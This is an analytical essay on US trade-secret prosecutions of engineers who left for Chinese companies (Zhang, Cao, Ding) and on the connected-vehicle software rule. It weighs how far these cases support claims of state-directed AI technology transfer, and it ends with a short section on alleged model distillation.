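Stolen code could help someone attack American cars, but banning Chinese cars would not prevent this, because the attack would come through a Tesla. Anyone who obtained firmware like the code Tesla accused Cao of copying could search it for flaws in cars already on the road. China has shown an interest in such flaws by requiring makers of automotive systems to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before fixing them.

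The argument that the concerns are separate is stronger. The legal duty to assist the state applies to companies whether or not they are honest, so it would be just as good a reason for the rule if Zhang and Cao had never copied anything. The argument about trust does depend on a company's conduct, but the public evidence in these cases doesn't show that XPeng asked for or received the files. The concerns also need different remedies, since keeping Chinese cars out of the country does not prevent an engineer in California from copying his employer's files, nor would tighter security at Apple stop a Chinese car from sending data to China.

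The Bureau's proposed rule also does not address employees' access to secrets, which a rule meant to prevent another case like Zhang's or Cao's would have to do. Much of the argument over the China Initiative was about whether officials treated people as suspects because of their ties to China. Under the proposed rule, software would not count as Chinese solely because Chinese citizens had worked on it. An American carmaker could employ a Chinese engineer on its automated-driving software in California, but it would need permission to use software from a team in Guangzhou.

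### The rule in December 2026

The software ban has begun to affect cars that Americans already buy. Ford and other carmakers were seeking permission to keep selling models built in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Bea (2026) notes in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* that Ford's request covers the Lincoln Nautilus, a sport utility vehicle whose software is installed in China. Ford's difficulty is unrelated to stolen secrets, since the ban can apply to an American company because of where its software comes from.

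The 2025 rule does not cover heavy trucks and buses, which officials left out because their supply chains were complex. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, officials called the threat from Chinese involvement in commercial vehicles "acute" and said they intended to issue a separate rule "in the near future".

A bill under discussion in Congress in July 2026 would go further by adding limits on Chinese ownership, which could affect even carmakers with headquarters outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the Connected Vehicle Security Act would need substantial changes before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

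The bill had not passed by early December. The latest House text covers vehicles and technology linked to Iran and North Korea as well as China and Russia, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*. The bill's restrictions on vehicles and software would begin in 2027 and those on hardware in 2030, much like the existing rule. Even where the bill overlaps with the rule, a law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

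Carmakers have also pressed for tougher limits. Before a US-China summit planned for 24 September, industry groups urged Trump to keep Chinese manufacturers out of the US market, citing security and competition, according to Chiang (2026) in *US auto groups press Trump to block Chinese automakers from the market*. By November they were still pushing for a complete ban. Rivers (2026), in *U.S. Automakers Still Pushing For Complete Ban Of Chinese Cars*, sorted their arguments into two groups, surveillance and an unwillingness to compete with cheaper cars, neither of which is about trade-secret theft.

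Trump has been more open to Chinese companies than the industry would like. In a Fox News interview in September, shortly before the summit, he said he would be "okay" with a Chinese company building cars in the United States if it hired Americans. He opposed importing Chinese cars, including from factories in Mexico. A Democratic senator suggested that Trump planned to let Chinese cars in as part of a larger deal, but Trump called this a "phony rumor," according to a Reuters report quoted in *A Chinese Car Built in America Is Still a Chinese Connected Car* (Manney, 2026).

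Analysts quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times doubted that the offer meant much. Chi (2026), in *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture*, noted that no formal policy backed it, and one analyst said that a factory could take three or four years to build and that American policy might have changed by then. The rule is a more immediate obstacle, because it bars Chinese carmakers from selling cars in the United States, even those they build there. Unless the administration changed the rule, XPeng would need specific permission to sell cars from an American factory. The 2024 proposal suggested that the Bureau might, as one condition of such permission, require the company to assemble and install all the connectivity hardware and regulated software in the United States.

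## How far do the cases support broader claims about AI technology transfer?

The cases show that two engineers copied files from American companies before going to work for a Chinese carmaker. People who cite the cases as evidence of AI technology transfer usually make a broader argument: that an engineer took the material, a Chinese company received it and used it, the Chinese state directed the taking, and the result changed China's standing in AI. The public evidence supports only the first of these claims.

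| Claim | Zhang | Cao |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer took the material | Proved for one schematic | Admitted |
| It reached a Chinese company | Not shown | Not shown, but disputed |
| The company used it | Not shown | Not shown, with some evidence against |
| The Chinese state directed the taking | Not alleged | Not alleged |
| It changed China's standing in AI | No evidence | No evidence |

Zhang's guilty plea covers only the circuit schematic, though he separately admitted taking much more. Cao admitted copying the code, but he settled, so no court decided whether it was a trade secret or whether he had broken the law.

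Apple had the laptop with Zhang's files within about four days of his main downloads, and no public evidence shows that the files went any further. Cao could more plausibly have passed files to XMotors, because he went on to work there for almost three months, but Tesla's evidence about the thumb drive was inconclusive.

Nobody has publicly alleged that XPeng built anything from Apple's schematic. In Cao's case, the reported source-code comparison is evidence that XPeng did not use the code at issue, though the comparison's result and scope remain uncertain.

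Neither the prosecutors nor Tesla alleged that the Chinese government directed either man, and the match with industrial policy that Demers relied on can't establish that it did.

The claim about China's standing would be hard to prove even if XPeng had received all the files. Someone would have to show that the files led Chinese developers to a specific advance they would not otherwise have made so soon. Apple's schematic came from a car that Apple never sold. Tesla's code came from a working product, but no public evidence links it to a Chinese advance.

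The files also differ in how closely they relate to AI. An AI system may run on a circuit board, but the board's schematic doesn't show how the system was trained to drive. Cao's files were much more closely related to AI because they included the code that Tesla used to train its neural network. Still, driving software is a small part of AI, and training code is of limited use without suitable data and computing power.

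### How much does the missing proof matter?

Supporters of the broad claim can reply that missing proof of delivery is weak evidence against it in cases like these. If a company or the FBI stops an engineer before he delivers the files, there will be no delivery to find, whatever he intended. If he does deliver them, the proof may be on a server in China that an American court can't easily inspect.

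The gaps in the evidence do not prove innocence. Apple caught Zhang so quickly that the lack of any known delivery reveals very little about his plans. This argument is weaker for Cao, because Tesla had two years to gather evidence and obtained thousands of XMotors' documents. Delivery and use remain possible in both cases, but the argument is not evidence that either happened.

The argument that delivery was interrupted gives less support to the claim that the state directed the theft. Any instruction would have come before the material was taken, so the interruption doesn't explain why nobody has found one. Investigators could have missed it, especially if it passed through people in China, but they had four years to look before Zhang pleaded guilty.

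If an arrest kept the files from reaching XPeng, they could not have improved China's standing in AI. Anyone who thinks stolen files strengthened Chinese AI has to argue that some were delivered, and should then be able to point to an effect on what Chinese companies can build.

### The same conduct without a Chinese employer

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. According to Waymo, he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files in December 2015, shortly before he resigned. He then co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought in 2016. Waymo sued Uber and settled in February 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

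The judge in that suit, William Alsup, referred the matter to federal prosecutors. In August 2019 the office prosecuting Zhang charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, and Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, compared with Zhang's 120 days. Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

Levandowski's conduct was close to Zhang's and Cao's, but no Chinese employer was involved. Copying files before leaving for a competitor is therefore poor evidence that an engineer is working for a foreign state. The evidence about the new employer was stronger in Levandowski's case. Before Uber completed its purchase of Otto, investigators hired to examine Otto's staff had reported that he still had Google files. Nothing comparable about XMotors is public.

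One American case can't show that such thefts are equally common among engineers who leave for American and Chinese companies. Chinese demand for self-driving engineers may well have led to thefts that would not otherwise have happened. The consequences can also differ. Waymo could sue Uber in a court with power over the whole company, but the judge in Cao's case ruled that XMotors did not have to copy the computers of its Chinese parent's executives.

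### What do the larger counts add?

In December 2018 Demers told senators that more than 90 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage cases over the previous seven years involved China, as did more than two-thirds of its trade-secret theft cases. The department's web page on the China Initiative later gave lower shares, about 80 percent for economic espionage and 60 percent for trade-secret theft.

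These figures are good evidence that a large share of the trade-secret cases American prosecutors pursue involve China, but they don't measure how often engineers steal. The higher percentage covers only cases alleging an intended benefit to a foreign state, so it mainly compares China with other foreign governments. For ordinary trade-secret theft, the department counted cases with "some nexus" to China, which can be as little as a job offer from a private Chinese company.

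The shares also depend on where investigators look. Suppose 100 engineers leaving for Chinese companies and 100 leaving for American ones all take files, and prosecutors charge 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. China would account for 60 percent of the cases even though both groups behaved identically. A programme that gives priority to China could produce this difference, and so could American companies' preference for settling disputes with one another in civil court. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard Tesla's suit against Cao, raised a similar concern about the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He made no finding to that effect and let the case go to trial.

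The known cases can also understate Chinese theft, because companies miss some thefts and keep quiet about others.

A broader list from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. Where CSIS could identify the actor and intent, 49 percent of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens. Hacking accounted for 46 percent, and 54 percent of incidents sought commercial technology.

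The CSIS list includes Zhang under July 2018 and Jizhong Chen, the second Apple engineer, under January 2019, but not Cao. CSIS left out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities, as well as most smuggling cases and espionage against American companies in China. Tesla sued Cao as an individual, so the lawsuit exclusion may not strictly apply to him, but CSIS did not set out to count private lawsuits.

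CSIS calls the list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like", and thinks the total is probably too low. It also notes that a rise in incidents may partly reflect more reporting. But some entries overstate the evidence. CSIS lists Peter Kisang Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, twice, once for his indictment and again for his sentence. It also states as fact that Chen stole secrets to benefit a Chinese company, though he had pleaded not guilty and had no known conviction.

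Later events can also change how well an entry supports the broader claims. The list includes an attempt by Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and the consultant Walter Liew to steal DuPont's method for making a white pigment. A jury convicted Liew in 2014. But in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang and three subsidiaries and cannot bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

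Taken together, the CSIS entries are strong evidence that Chinese state espionage is real and extensive. But Zhang's inclusion doesn't show that his case was state espionage, since two-fifths of the classified incidents involved private citizens.

### Is theft the main route?

Hannas and Chang (2019), two analysts at Georgetown University, offer the most direct challenge to using such cases as the model for AI transfer. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, they surveyed Chinese policy documents and other online material and judged that the main practices behind AI-related transfers are not illegal. These practices include studying abroad, joint research, investing in foreign companies and opening laboratories in the United States.

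Hannas and Chang place a large "extralegal" category between legal transfers and outright theft, which includes talent programmes and technology transfer centres. They call these transfers extralegal because outsiders usually can't see them well enough to judge whether they are legal. They suspect that most transfers may be unknown outside China.

On this account, Zhang and Cao's copying of files was the illegal part of an otherwise ordinary way of transferring technology. XMotors could lawfully open a California office and hire experienced engineers, who brought their general skills with them. Those skills may have been worth more to XPeng than a schematic for Apple's circuit board.

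The method is limited because open sources reveal conferences and investment funds better than secret theft. Hannas and Chang left open how much espionage contributes. They could trace broad technology priorities to state directives, but usually could not trace the collection of a specific technology to a particular office. Since the lack of a public order is normal, it does little to weaken suspicions of a hidden state role, but this finding is not evidence of such a role in any given case.

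Twelve days after Zhang's arrest, Kania presented *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership* (2018) to a House committee. She argued that both legal and illegal transfers had accelerated Chinese innovation, but that it would be "arrogant, even dangerous" to claim that China could not innovate. By her figures, China produced 27.7 percent of the world's academic AI research in 2017, and its AI start-ups received nearly half of global AI start-up funding.

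Those figures measure volume more than quality, but they make it hard to attribute China's position to files that two engineers copied in 2018. Theft could still matter, because a company with capable engineers can do more with stolen code. Kania thought China's main weakness was a shortage of talent, citing LinkedIn figures of about 50,000 AI engineers in China and nearly a million in the United States. That shortage gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to recruit in California, whether or not the Chinese government encouraged them.

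*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a 2025 report by former US intelligence analyst Darren Tromblay for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes the strongest case for a directed campaign. Tromblay names Zhang and argues that several people targeting one technology, as in the Apple thefts of 2018, suggests coordinated collection. He adds that Weibao Wang, the third Apple defendant, left for China and became an executive at a joint venture between Baidu and the carmaker Geely. The Baidu connection is relevant because, as Kania noted, China had made the company responsible for a national autonomous vehicle platform.

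That appointment shows that the accusations did not stop Wang from getting a senior job in the industry. It doesn't show that Baidu sought Apple's files or that anyone coordinated the three engineers. ITIF has much better evidence in some of its other examples. Chinese officials gave Liew "directives" at a banquet and later sent him a list of priority technologies. Chinese aerospace bodies asked Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, for help with specific technical problems. Nobody has produced similar evidence about Zhang.

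ITIF also assumes that any expertise or technology given to a Chinese entity will help China militarily, because Beijing has a policy of sharing civilian advances with its armed forces. By that reasoning, every engineer who took a job at XPeng would be helping China's military, whether or not he stole anything. This may support limiting Chinese companies' research offices in the United States, as Tromblay wants Congress to consider, but the thefts are almost irrelevant to that argument.

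### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

One prosecution can't establish the broad claim, but Ding's supports it better than Zhang's because Ding's files concerned the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

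Ding had also founded Zhisuan, a company in China, and prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he would help China gain internationally competitive computing power.

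Prosecutors won seven espionage convictions against Ding in January 2026. On 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Timing was a large part of the problem, because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from September 2023 onwards, months after he had uploaded the files. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the start, and that when he downloaded the files to a personal laptop that December, it was part of the same crime. Chhabria told them they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic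 espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

In an earlier ruling reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria had held that § 1831 does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Prosecutors still failed on the easier question of whom Ding meant to benefit, even though they had far more evidence of state links than anyone has made public about Zhang or Cao.

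Evidence of delivery was missing in Ding's case too. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered none showing he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Because Ding ran Zhisuan himself, keeping the files was closer to delivering them than it was in Zhang's case, but a founder's possession of files still doesn't prove that his company used them.

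On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release. In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. The sanctions law covers foreign companies that take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, and does not require proof that they acted for the Chinese state.

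### Copying models through their outputs

A newer allegation concerns distillation rather than a departing engineer. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to an existing AI model and trains another model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

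Zhang's and Cao's cases are almost no help in judging the accusation that Chinese AI companies trained their models on answers from other companies' models. The useful evidence would be records of who queried those models, how many answers they collected and what they trained on them. If a Chinese company collected the answers itself, nobody would need to prove that someone else had passed them to it, and comparing the two models might help show whether it had used them. Even proof that a company copied a model would not show that the Chinese government had directed it to.
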